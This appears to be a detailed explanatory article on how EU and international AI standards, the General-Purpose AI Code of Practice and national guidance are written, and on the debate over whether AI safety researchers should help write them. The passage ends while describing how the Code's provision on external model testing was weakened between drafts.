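# AI safety researchers' work on standards and codes of practice

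## How AI standards, codes and guidance are written

Laws on artificial intelligence usually state what developers must achieve and leave the method to other documents. Under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, the provider of a high-risk AI system (one that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights) must manage its risks so that those remaining are "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify who judges this or by what test. Standards bodies, expert groups and government agencies write the documents that supply such details. Some AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, spend part of their time helping to write them. Their colleagues disagree about whether this is a good use of time, and much of the disagreement is about how the documents are written and what a developer risks by ignoring them.

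Standards have large gaps to fill. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), in a guide to EU standard-setting last updated in 2025, list what a standard could add on acceptable risk alone: to whom the risk must be acceptable, which mix of experts should judge it, which techniques suit estimating it, and which hazards any competent practitioner should check. In food safety, experts can often set a numerical limit, such as a maximum lead content in parts per million. Pouget and colleagues think AI experts are unlikely to manage this, because the field is too varied and its products too new. They expect AI standards to prescribe processes instead, which will require expert judgement to carry out.

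### Three kinds of text

A technical standard is a document, adopted by consensus at a recognised standards body, that sets rules or guidelines for common, repeated use. The international bodies ISO and IEC write AI standards in a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up their own joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 in preparation. CEN and CENELEC are independent of the EU institutions, and their members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. In each country, a national mirror committee of companies, public authorities, universities and associations agrees on the country's comments and votes and picks its experts for JTC 21 or SC 42.

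A European standard gains the special status of a harmonised standard if CEN and CENELEC write it at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

A code of practice is a set of commitments that companies may choose to sign. The important one for AI safety is the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. It covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can be used for many tasks. According to the Commission, its AI Office, which enforces the rules on these models, organised the work and appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting.

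National guidance is a government body's recommendations to developers, such as those from the US standards agency NIST or the UK AI Security Institute. Agency staff usually write it, and they often invite public comment on a draft before finalizing it. The agency decides what goes in, without needing an outside committee's agreement or a vote by countries.

### What legal force each one has

Harmonised standards carry the most weight. If a provider follows one, Article 40 of the AI Act requires authorities to presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission describes this "presumption of conformity" as a shift in the burden of proof, since the authority must show that the system falls short. An annex to the standard maps its clauses to the Act's requirements. Providers may instead ignore the standard, interpret the law themselves and argue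 their own case.

A standard gives no presumption of conformity with the Act until the Commission cites it, and international standards do not give one by themselves. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that it had examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, and found it unsuitable for the Act's requirement on quality management. The two define "risk" differently. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects individuals. The brief adds that a European standard has to contain requirements, because a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity.

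The Code is based on Article 56 of the Act, which requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice and allows academics, civil society groups and independent experts to support the drafting. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate, so signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. This benefit is weaker than a presumption of compliance. According to the Code's text, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

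A developer that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, but must show compliance another way. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the developer's measures with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models. A developer can also sign only part of the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and must show by other means that it meets the duties covered by the other chapters.

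National guidance is not binding unless a law or a contract refers to it. For example, if a government department wrote a piece of guidance into a contract to buy AI software, the supplier would have a contractual duty to the department to follow it.

### The life of a European standard

EN 18286 is the first European standard written to support the AI Act. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, meaning the procedures and records a company uses to keep its products in line with the law. The standard took almost three and a half years to go from request to legal effect.

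The Commission adopted its request on 22 May 2023, over a year before the Act was final, and amended it in 2025. A request sets out the legal requirements that the standards must cover and a delivery date. This one covers ten subjects: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements). Standards bodies may refuse a request, but Pouget and colleagues note that they usually accept, even when they doubt they can meet the delivery date.

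Working groups inside JTC 21, made up of experts appointed by the national committees, then write a working draft. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts, and a code of conduct obliges them to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even against their employers' preferences if necessary. They prefer to build on suitable ISO/IEC texts where they exist. The draft moves on once the experts agree unanimously or, failing that, reach consensus. Commission officials attend as observers and advise on the law, but do not draft. In February 2025 they reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act and found problems with the level of technical detail and how the standards fitted together.

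Outsiders see little of this stage because experts may not reveal working drafts or discussions. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry after a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, and announced on 27 November 2026 that it had asked the European Commission to be more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The next stage is public enquiry, in which the national bodies receive a complete draft, vote on it and send comments. Before the enquiry, the Commission checks whether the draft is fit for eventual citation, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). For EN 18286, the enquiry ran for twelve weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that 17 organisations with partner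 or liaison status in JTC 21, such as trade union and consumer groups, could also comment.

Each formal comment on a draft fills one row of a standard table. The commenter identifies the clause or line, classes the point as general, technical or editorial, gives the reason for the objection and proposes replacement wording. The committee responds in the last column. A researcher's comment that a draft "neglects evaluation science" gives the working group no text to accept or refuse unless it also proposes a sentence for a numbered clause.

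The working group then resolves the comments. National bodies often ask for opposite changes, and the experts must find a compromise or reject one side. A country whose request is rejected may later vote against the standard. The experts can also drop the contested material, but Pouget and colleagues warn that the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission requested. If the comments are very negative, the whole draft may go back for rewriting and a second enquiry.

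A formal vote normally follows, in which national bodies accept or reject the revised text and may propose only minor edits. CEN and CENELEC changed this procedure for the delayed AI standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. It also confirmed that if a draft passes the enquiry vote and the formal vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry will be held for the next version of the standard. A working group can therefore agree with a researcher's comment and still publish the first edition without acting on it.

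A published standard has legal effect in the EU only after the Commission has assessed it against its request and the Act and cited it in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such decisions, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after citation, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference. If the requested standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission, under certain conditions, to write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards.

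### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

All ten subjects of the Commission's request fall under the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The JRC brief states that the request excludes the duties on general-purpose models, which the Code covers. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model. Its chapter on safety and security is for the few whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work.

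Most research on frontier models, the most capable ones of the day, is therefore far more relevant to the Code than to the work of JTC 21. The Code's safety and security chapter is the relevant European text for researchers who design tests for whether a model could help build a biological weapon, or who study how to keep control of a model that acts on its own. JTC 21 is a better fit for work on robustness, human oversight or data quality. The two overlap, though, because according to the JRC brief the requested standards should also work for high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model. Much of the existing international work does not address generative AI.

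The Commission chose this division and could change it, because Article 40 also provides for harmonised standards on general-purpose models. Researchers could not simply have started such a standard themselves in JTC 21. According to ETUC's newsletter, on 30 September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed the registration of all new proposals without a direct link to the Commission's request, a pause tied to the public enquiry on the requested standards. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, whereas, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law has postponed those on high-risk systems.

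### Ways for a researcher to take part

The options below run from the lightest to the heaviest.

1. Answering a consultation. The drafters of the Code received more than 1,600 written submissions over three rounds, and any stakeholder may comment on a European standard at public enquiry. Agencies that write national guidance often publish drafts for comment too. The researcher joins nothing, and has no say in what happens to the submission afterwards.

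2. Commenting through a national mirror committee. This means joining the national standards body's committee, usually for a fee, and persuading its other members, since what reaches JTC 21 is the country's comment. Even reading the draft can cost money: DIN (2026) lists the German draft of EN 18286 from €149.80.

3. Sitting in a working group. A national committee appoints the researcher as an expert, or an organisation with liaison status sends them. They see drafts long before the public does and take part in forming the consensus, on condition of confidentiality.

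4. Supplying draft text. A working group needs someone to write the first version of a clause, and the others then argue over that version. Contributors assign the exploitation rights in their text to CEN and CENELEC, though they may go on using their own material so long as this does not harm the common work.

5. Editing or chairing. An editor maintains the draft and turns the group's decisions into wording, while a convenor runs the meetings and steers the group towards consensus. These posts do not all go to large companies. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, holds the convenorship of the working group responsible for EN 18286 and for the standard on AI risk management. The nearest equivalent for the Code was to be one of the thirteen experts, the chairs and vice-chairs, and for that the AI Office had to choose you.

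## Three views on whether safety researchers should do this work

Some safety researchers think more of their colleagues should help write standards and codes. Others think researchers should stick to research, because these documents do little to restrain the companies that build the most capable models. A middle position is that standards bodies should handle settled questions and faster institutions should handle new ones.

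Cihon (2019) argues at length in *Standards for AI Governance* that safety researchers should take part in standards work, and Roberts and Ziosi (2025) argue at length in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* for dividing the work. The case for staying with research is more scattered. Some of its bluntest statements are replies to a 2022 forum post, and several of its premises come from people who favour standards, including Cihon.

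### Taking part

Peter Cihon wrote the 2019 report as a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The argument, as Cihon and later supporters make it, has five premises:

1. Standards bodies will write rules for AI whether or not safety researchers join them.
2. Regulators, courts and customers will rely on those rules.
3. Few of the people writing them know much about the risks from the most capable systems.
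4. Committees give weight to technical argument, so a single expert can change a text.
5. The improvement is worth more than the research that the expert gives up.

All but the last are claims of fact, which evidence could confirm or refute. The last also needs a judgement about how much the research is worth.

In 2019, the claim that standards bodies would write AI rules with or without safety researchers was still partly a forecast. SC 42 was young, and its group on trustworthiness was drafting three technical reports, one of them on the robustness of neural networks. Cihon based the forecast on national interest, because the US and Chinese governments had both named international AI standards as a priority, and a country that stays away risks a standard that suits its competitors' firms. JTC 21's published standards have since borne the forecast out. If a committee will produce a text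 in any case, though, a researcher can claim credit only for the difference their participation makes to it.

The evidence that people will rely on standards came mostly from other fields. ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, had nearly 40,000 certifications in 159 countries in 2017. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had more than 360,000 in 171 countries, although certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. Cihon gives several reasons for this spread. Regulators cite standards in binding rules, and governments write them into purchasing contracts, as the US Department of Defense does for software. Large companies require their suppliers to follow them. Following a standard can also protect a firm in a lawsuit or lower its insurance premiums.

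The EU's AI Act has since added a stronger incentive, the presumption of conformity. Standards may matter even where no such law exists. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through tort law, which lets people sue over harm caused by someone else's carelessness. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) says that future regulation may refer to standards that developers must meet.

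However, frontier developers may not rely on a standard that others do, and certification does not guarantee results. Cihon concedes that ISO 14001 "has not solved larger environmental challenges". Hallensleben (2025), who chairs JTC 21, places its standards at a late stage of the value chain, close to the finished product. Every provider of high-risk systems in Europe could follow them fully without changing how anyone trains a frontier model, so the premise is much more likely to hold for the Code than for most of the committee work.

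Cihon's evidence that safety expertise was scarce was mainly how few leading AI organisations took part in standards work. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the US committee that mirrors SC 42, and none sat on the British one. Few people from these organisations had volunteered for the AI ethics working groups at IEEE, the engineers' professional association that also writes standards.

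This premise is the most outdated. The speakers in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules*, a panel on global AI standards, included OpenAI's AI standards lead and a Google DeepMind employee who works on standards. Safety organisations now take part too. James Gealy of SaferAI is co-leading JTC 21's project on AI risk management, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. Holtman (2023), in *Open positions*, advertised for two or three full-time analysts at the AI Standards Lab, a group that drafts contributions on AI risk management, including catastrophic risks, for JTC 21. However, the experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed still described OpenAI as largely absent from standards-making.

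It is unclear how many committee members understand frontier safety, and this is hard to find out from outside because standards bodies publish very little about who drafts what. The number matters a good deal to a researcher deciding today whether to do this work, because the first such expert in a working group may notice things that nobody else would, while a fifth will probably notice much the same things as the other four.

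Cihon supports the claim that one expert can change a standard by comparing standards bodies with other places where experts give advice. Legislators hear expert testimony but need not turn it into law. The UN's groups of governmental experts can only make recommendations. A specialised regulator can give experts real power, but only if they join its staff and, for example, give up research. A standards committee generally requires technical reasons for changes to a draft, the resulting standard may acquire legal force, and committee members can keep their research jobs. Cihon concludes that standards bodies are "an efficient venue for engagement" for a researcher who wants to influence regulation worldwide.

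This argument relies on how the committees are supposed to work, and its examples do not quite support the conclusion. The report's clearest case of influence is Microsoft's campaign to make its Open XML document format an ISO standard. Microsoft placed its experts on several national committees, which then influenced the discussion at ISO. That required spare staff in many countries, which a researcher doing this work in their spare time does not have. Cihon also acknowledges that technical reasoning rarely leads to a single answer, and that different versions of a standard favour different parties. Influence requires expertise, money, timely information about what the committee is doing and knowledge of how the institution works. Cihon thought that AI researchers had the first two but lacked the others.

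The research time that standards work takes up got more attention in 2022. On 8 August, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer and policy researcher, published *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum with Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The three describe standards as a way to spread good safety practice and as a precursor to regulation. They list practices that might be worth standardising and recommend bringing safety experts into existing standards bodies. In a footnote, they warn against treating lightly the other work researchers could do in the time this would take. Cihon endorsed the warning in a reply and suggested that laboratories employ dedicated standards staff, so that researchers need only help occasionally.

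Supporters ask researchers to join only some committees. Cihon recommends topics that matter for advanced AI and that other participants have little reason to get right. Standards for self-driving cars don't meet the second condition, because countries already want to protect their citizens and carmakers their customers.

Cihon also sketched two standards that safety researchers might write. The first would begin as a checklist that a laboratory completes before a research project. The laboratory would specify precisely what the system should do, list the measures taken to make it robust, and describe the methods for assuring that it behaves as intended. Later versions would define which projects are high-risk and which precautions each level of risk requires, and outside certifiers would check compliance, perhaps by monitoring the use of large amounts of computing hardware. The second standard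 would be a common method for assessing what AI systems can do, which countries could use as the basis for an agreement.

### Staying with research

Leading AI companies have since published their own safety frameworks, which tie precautions to a model's measured capabilities, as later versions of Cihon's checklist do. The companies did not wait for a standards body, which is what sceptics would expect. By 2022 Cihon, whose report had made the original case for standards, expected it too. In the reply to O'Keefe and colleagues, Cihon wrote that a key limitation of standards is their difficulty influencing "the vanguard". Usually the leading developers work out a practice and a standard then spreads it to the rest of the industry, which raises the minimum level of safety. Cihon thought it possible to use standards to change what the leaders themselves do, but this would be unusual.

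The 2019 report helps to explain why. Some standards spread without enforcement. Telephone manufacturers, for example, adopt a common standard out of self-interest, because a telephone is worth more if it can call every other telephone. Safety standards are more like pollution standards, because the company bears the cost of compliance while much of the benefit goes to other people. A regulator, customers or the public therefore have to press the company to comply. This pressure is weaker when the work is further from a sale. A hospital buying diagnostic software can insist on a certificate for the product, but it has little reason to ask how a laboratory ran its experiments two years earlier. Cihon therefore thought a safety standard for basic research was unlikely to develop "without concerted effort from the AI community". World Trade Organization rules, which push countries towards international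 standards, would not help, because they cover only products and related processes.

The claim that standards rarely change what leading developers do is factual, and a researcher could test it. For a given safety practice, they could compare the date each leading developer first used it with the date a standard or code required it.

A sceptical reader of the 2022 post went further, making two arguments. The first was that any developer that is going to be safe will have to do more than a standard demands, so working through the standard clause by clause will only distract it. The second was that standards could slow down the most responsible developers and let one of the least responsible, which ignores the standards, build artificial general intelligence first.

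The first argument depends on a prediction about what safety will require, which nobody can test directly until the systems exist. Even if the prediction is right, the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone, because a standard that is too weak for a careful developer may still require a careless one to do more than it otherwise would, and the careless developer is presumably the greater concern. The argument holds only if compliance takes up effort that the careful developer would have spent on something better. That is possible, since the same small safety team may do both jobs, and a company could check by recording its staff's hours.

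The argument that standards slow careful developers is easier to examine. It is stronger for voluntary standards, which a developer can ignore without penalty, than for binding law, since a developer cannot escape the AI Act's duties by refusing to sign the Code. Under binding law, the argument applies only to developers that stay out of the European market and those that break the rules and escape punishment. Whether either case is common enough to change the order in which companies reach new capabilities is an empirical question. Researchers could start by comparing how long signatories and non-signatories take to release similar models.

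In the replies, a defender of standards also pointed out that web browsers work together because standards bodies agreed on common protocols. The sceptic answered that those protocols had led to countless security flaws, which engineers had patched after things went wrong. The defender thought it unrealistic to aim for no breaches at all, and cited encryption, where a widely used standard benefits from all the people who look for its weaknesses and fix them. The sceptic eventually accepted that standards can help with security, but still expected them to distract from aligning artificial general intelligence (making it pursue the goals its developers intend).

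Security engineers know a good deal about what a sound system looks like, and they can usually patch one that fails. Alignment researchers do not yet agree on how to tell whether a very capable system is safe, and an early failure could be too serious to repair. A single verdict on all standards work probably hides this difference. A specialist in protecting model weights from theft has a better case for joining a standards committee than a specialist in detecting deception by models.

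The best argument for staying with research seems to be that the committees lack material to standardise. Cihon wrote in 2019 that a standard for measuring capabilities "cannot come ahead of fundamental research". Krier, who welcomed the 2022 post, likewise replied that good standards first need a lot of work on measurement and assessment.

Recent writing suggests that the shortage persists. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It notes that carmakers can build theirs around ISO 26262 and that British law has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, but that frontier AI lacks relevant standards. In March 2026, the safety research organisation FAR.AI held a conference in Washington for more than 200 policymakers, researchers and technologists. Its account,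 *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*, reports a concern across many sessions that evaluations, standards and safety frameworks are not keeping pace with the technology they are supposed to govern.

If the methods do not exist, an expert on a committee can do little more than stop it from pretending that they do. In the laboratory, the same expert might invent a method that every later standard, code and company policy could use. On this view, research is also the better way to influence these documents, though it takes longer.

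A member of JTC 21 has argued that if experts cannot agree on how to verify that a certain kind of system is safe enough, the standard will contain no way for that system to comply. A company that must comply before selling in the EU could then never sell it there, so ignorance would lead to caution. But European standards remain optional, as the member partly acknowledged. Experts who cannot agree may also leave the subject out of the standard, which creates a gap rather than a prohibition. An expert who takes part might prevent that, so the argument gives some support to participation, though less than the member thought.

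Timing is another problem for the research-first position. Committees publish when their deadlines arrive, whether or not the science is ready, and the first edition tends to be the starting point for the second. But standards bodies revise their texts, and Cihon points to formal ISO and IEEE procedures for updating a standard as the state of the art advances. A researcher who spends three more years on research would miss the first edition but might contribute much more to the next.

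Some writers reject the choice between research and policy work. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical research and talent in AI governance, argues that governments need both targeted research to fill gaps in the available tools and more technical experts inside the institutions that set and enforce policy. That is surely right for the field as a whole, but what any one researcher should do now depends on which of the two has the greater shortage of people.

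### Dividing the work

Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi, both at Oxford, start by asking what standards bodies are good at and whether advanced AI needs it.

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. Some wrote standards in the traditional bodies, some worked for competing institutions such as business consortia, and some used standards in government or industry. The researchers used maximum variation sampling, which selects for variety, to guard against vested interests. One interviewee remarked that to some people who write standards, everything looks like a nail for ISO to hammer. Interviews were close to the only available method, since there are no public datasets on who adopts which standards.

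Roberts and Ziosi narrowed the subject to fairness in large language models. A model trained on text from the internet picks up the prejudices in that text and passes them on to every product built on it. They chose fairness because it is a relatively mature topic that the latest models have made harder again. Engineers have well-studied ways to reduce bias in a system that sorts job applicants into two groups, but they agree much less on what fairness means for a model that writes free text.

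The interviewees generally thought well of the standards bodies, citing their reputation, their procedures and the number of countries involved. SC 42, for example, has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. But the interviewees also identified four problems.

The first problem was weak adoption. Some companies have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, but interviewees called this an exception. Consortia and government institutes publish guidance and benchmarks that serve much the same purpose as formal standards, and potential users feel overwhelmed by the choice. Developers also change their models constantly, so a certificate may lose its value soon after a company receives it.

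Fairness also depends on values, but standards bodies are used to settling disputes on technical grounds. The US "four-fifths rule" treats a group's selection rate as a sign of possible discrimination if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. One interviewee said that deploying a system built to a standard based on that rule would be illegal in the UK. Several participants doubted that there could be an international standard for something so dependent on local law and context.

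Participation was also uneven. Civil society groups, small firms and countries of the Global South lacked the time and money to participate fully, and one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in the process. Some large technology companies had considerable influence, but some companies building the most advanced models stayed away because they had little need of the standards. A language model works without a fairness standard, whereas internet companies' products could not have worked together without agreed protocols.

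Finally, the process was slow. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Efforts to include more people had slowed it further, because members who attended irregularly reopened questions the group had almost settled.

Roberts and Ziosi distinguish standards from specifications. A standard gives guidance on rules and processes, while a specification sets detailed technical requirements. A standard is enough for a shipping container, because a manufacturer can build and test the container from its dimensions and performance requirements. An advanced AI system also needs a specification. A standard might require a developer to evaluate its model, and it might describe the stages of a proper evaluation, but someone still has to supply the actual tests, such as the benchmarks of MLCommons, an engineering consortium.

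Roberts and Ziosi consider three ways to organise this. The first is for new organisations to displace the traditional bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did when ISO tried and failed to standardise the internet. They reject this because companies had their own reasons to agree on internet protocols but have weaker reasons to agree on strict safety rules. The traditional bodies already have links to governments and established certification processes, which can supply some of the missing incentive. The second is for the traditional bodies to use their fast-track procedures more often. But these procedures reduce scrutiny, increase the risk that companies will capture the process, and are still slower than a consortium or a government AI safety institute.

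Roberts and Ziosi prefer a partnership between standards bodies and faster institutions. Standards bodies would keep to "trailing-edge" problems, meaning well-established ones that a general process or management standard can address. The faster institutions would write the "leading-edge" specifications and keep them up to date, and standards bodies would draw on these for the technical details of their own higher-level texts. Roberts and Ziosi observe that ISO has already been moving towards the trailing edge since the 1990s.

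According to the study, its case is not meant to be representative or to generalise to every area. The problem of values that it found in work on fairness probably applies only in part to catastrophic risks. Hardly anyone in any country, whatever its equality laws, defends helping a terrorist to build a biological weapon, though people will still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The problems of speed and missing consensus seem at least as bad for catastrophic risks, since methods for testing dangerous capabilities are newer than methods for measuring bias.

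The evidence is also expert opinion, from fifty interviews with people selected for their variety. Such interviews can show which problems exist, but not how common each one is or how much difference it makes. The complaint about weak adoption concerns voluntary international standards, and Roberts and Ziosi expect the European standards for the AI Act to have many more users. Europe has been no faster, though, as the history of EN 18286 shows.

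Standards bodies have not accepted the proposed division either. According to AI Standards Hub, Gealy also edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for advanced language models. These subjects are about as close to the leading edge as a formal text could get. If the document is useful and current when it appears, that will count against the claim that standards bodies should leave such subjects alone.

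Other writers also divide the work, but between different partners. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) presents government safety institutes as a source of expertise for standards bodies. Marcel2, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that NIST is suited to measuring complex qualities of language models and would prefer the US government to fund private or academic benchmarks instead. Specialist groups can also write a specification themselves. According to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, an organisation called Security Level 5 has advertised for someone to lead work on a security standard for AI data centres that would protect frontier systems against attacks by states.

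Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, use political controversy rather than technical maturity to decide who should oversee a standard. University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports their proposal that the European Commission should preside over standards, in the form of common specifications, for digital products that provoke significant political disagreement. Yeung cites JTC 21's work on high-risk AI as an example of standards that need a more open and publicly accountable process. Their proposal would deal with the problem of values better than a partnership with an engineering consortium, which has no more authority than ISO to decide what is fair, but it would not obviously be faster.

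Roberts and Ziosi write about institutions, not individual researchers, but their work fairly clearly implies that a researcher who designs tests for dangerous capabilities should publish them through a safety institute or a consortium and let others write the general standard that refers to them. The researcher would then still spend most of their time on research.

The plan's weak point is that someone has to hand the specification over to a standards body. If nobody does, a researcher may write an excellent test that no legally significant text ever mentions. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a forum founded by leading AI firms, have formal liaisons with the ISO/IEC committee, but Roberts and Ziosi found that relationships between the standards bodies and the safety institutes "appear weak". Cihon describes an international procedure that lets an approved outside organisation submit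 a finished specification to ISO and IEC for a vote of the national bodies. More than a hundred standards had passed this way by 2019, though Roberts and Ziosi regard even this procedure as slow compared with AI development.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions. The first two are whether a researcher's work changes the text, and whether that change alters what some developer does. The work matters only if both happen. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one proposal in ten gets into the final text, and that nine times out of ten the developers would have done what the proposal required anyway. Then one proposal in a hundred changes anyone's conduct. If instead half of all proposals succeed and half of those make a difference, the figure is one in four. People with identical values could disagree completely about committee work because they estimate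 these two numbers differently.

The case for taking part depends on researchers changing the texts substantially and making points that nobody else would have made. Comparing drafts with final versions would show which proposals survived, but not what the text would have looked like without the people who proposed them. Even that comparison is difficult for European standards, because their working drafts are confidential.

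The sceptics' doubts about whether standards and codes change what developers do are stronger for the leading companies than for other developers. The case for this work may therefore depend on which developers a researcher considers most dangerous. A higher industry-wide minimum is less useful to someone who fears the frontier laboratories than to someone who fears the careless imitators a year behind them.

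Work on standards and codes of practice can take time away from research. Cihon stressed in 2019 that experts on committees can continue their research, which is true but leaves open how much they can still do. The loss also depends on the researcher. A week away from the laboratory sets the field back more if the researcher was about to solve something, and usually nobody knows that in advance.

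A safety researcher could agree that standards and codes of practice matter and that the committees writing them need expertise, and still conclude that a standards specialist with access to good researchers would do the job better. But dividing the work this way saves researchers time only if the specialist understands the research well enough to defend it in a meeting without a researcher present.

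## What researchers shaped in the EU Code of Practice

Standards committees keep their working drafts confidential, so the Code is the best place to look for evidence that safety researchers can change a text. Its drafters published three drafts before the final version and explained many of their changes in the second. Several drafters were safety researchers, so it is hard to think of a rule-making process where researchers would have a better chance of influencing the text.

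### Who held the pen

The AI Office divided the drafting among four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three, on risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance, wrote the Safety and Security chapter. Nine of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led these three groups.

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, chaired the group on technical mitigation. As *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) notes, Bengio also chaired the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence on risks from advanced AI. Daniel Privitera, one of the technical mitigation group's two vice-chairs, was that report's lead writer and ran the KIRA Center, a Berlin non-profit working on AI policy. The other vice-chair, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had advised the British government and helped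 found its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute.

Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment. Its vice-chairs were Alexander Zacherl, who had worked at the British institute and at DeepMind, and Marta Ziosi, who studied standards bodies with Huw Roberts. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament working at Stanford, chaired the governance group. Its vice-chairs were Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student and lead author of *Position*, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who had co-written the 2022 forum post recommending that safety experts join standards bodies.

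Most of the nine therefore came from research on AI safety or AI governance, and some people objected. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal scholarship site, complained that the drafting was led by academics, many of whom had no legal expertise or experience of standardisation. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society".

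The chairs also did not need consensus, unlike the convenor of a standards working group, so they could keep a provision that most participants disliked. But they could not give the text legal effect themselves. That required developers to be willing to sign it, and the AI Office and the AI Board to judge it adequate.

### The timetable

The dates below are the Commission's, and the counts are those the drafters gave in their opening statements.

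| Date | Step | Comments due | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | Call for participants and public consultation | September 2024 | 427 |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary, held online | | |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 28 November 2024 | 354 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 30 March 2025 | |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text | | |

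The European Commission's web page tracking the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists slightly more consultation responses, over 430, and nearly 1,000 attendees at the opening plenary.

The drafters had three weeks between the deadline for comments on the first draft and the publication of the second. In that time they had an average of about 17 submissions a day to review, and they also rewrote the text and briefed both the AI Board and a working group of the European Parliament. They warned in the opening statement to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that where a passage had not changed, they might not have got to it yet. A commenter whose proposal was not adopted in December therefore could not tell whether the drafters had rejected it or run out of time.

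The last round was slower and much harder to follow. The drafters published the final text more than three months after comments on the third draft closed, with no version in between. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reports that criticism of the third draft led to a pause, during which the developers consulted further.

### Testing by outsiders

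The provision on external evaluation has the most eventful history. The AI Act itself requires little external evaluation. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, mentions testing models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", which lets developers do all of it in-house.

Safety researchers had wanted more outside testing for some time. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), whose co-authors included Bengio and Anderljung, argued that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and give outside researchers and auditors access to do the same. The first draft of the Code included much of this. Developers would have had to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of every model with systemic risk, for example by the AI Office and third-party evaluators, according to The Decoder's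 *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*.

In December the drafters cut back the measure on outside assessment. Under the second draft, a developer could skip outside assessment of a risk if it had the expertise to do the work itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. The drafters explained in a note that developers had said there were too few established evaluators, that the measure might turn into a system of pre-approval, and that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous. Other participants wanted mandatory testing before deployment. The drafters tried to satisfy both, but the result was closer to what the developers had asked for.

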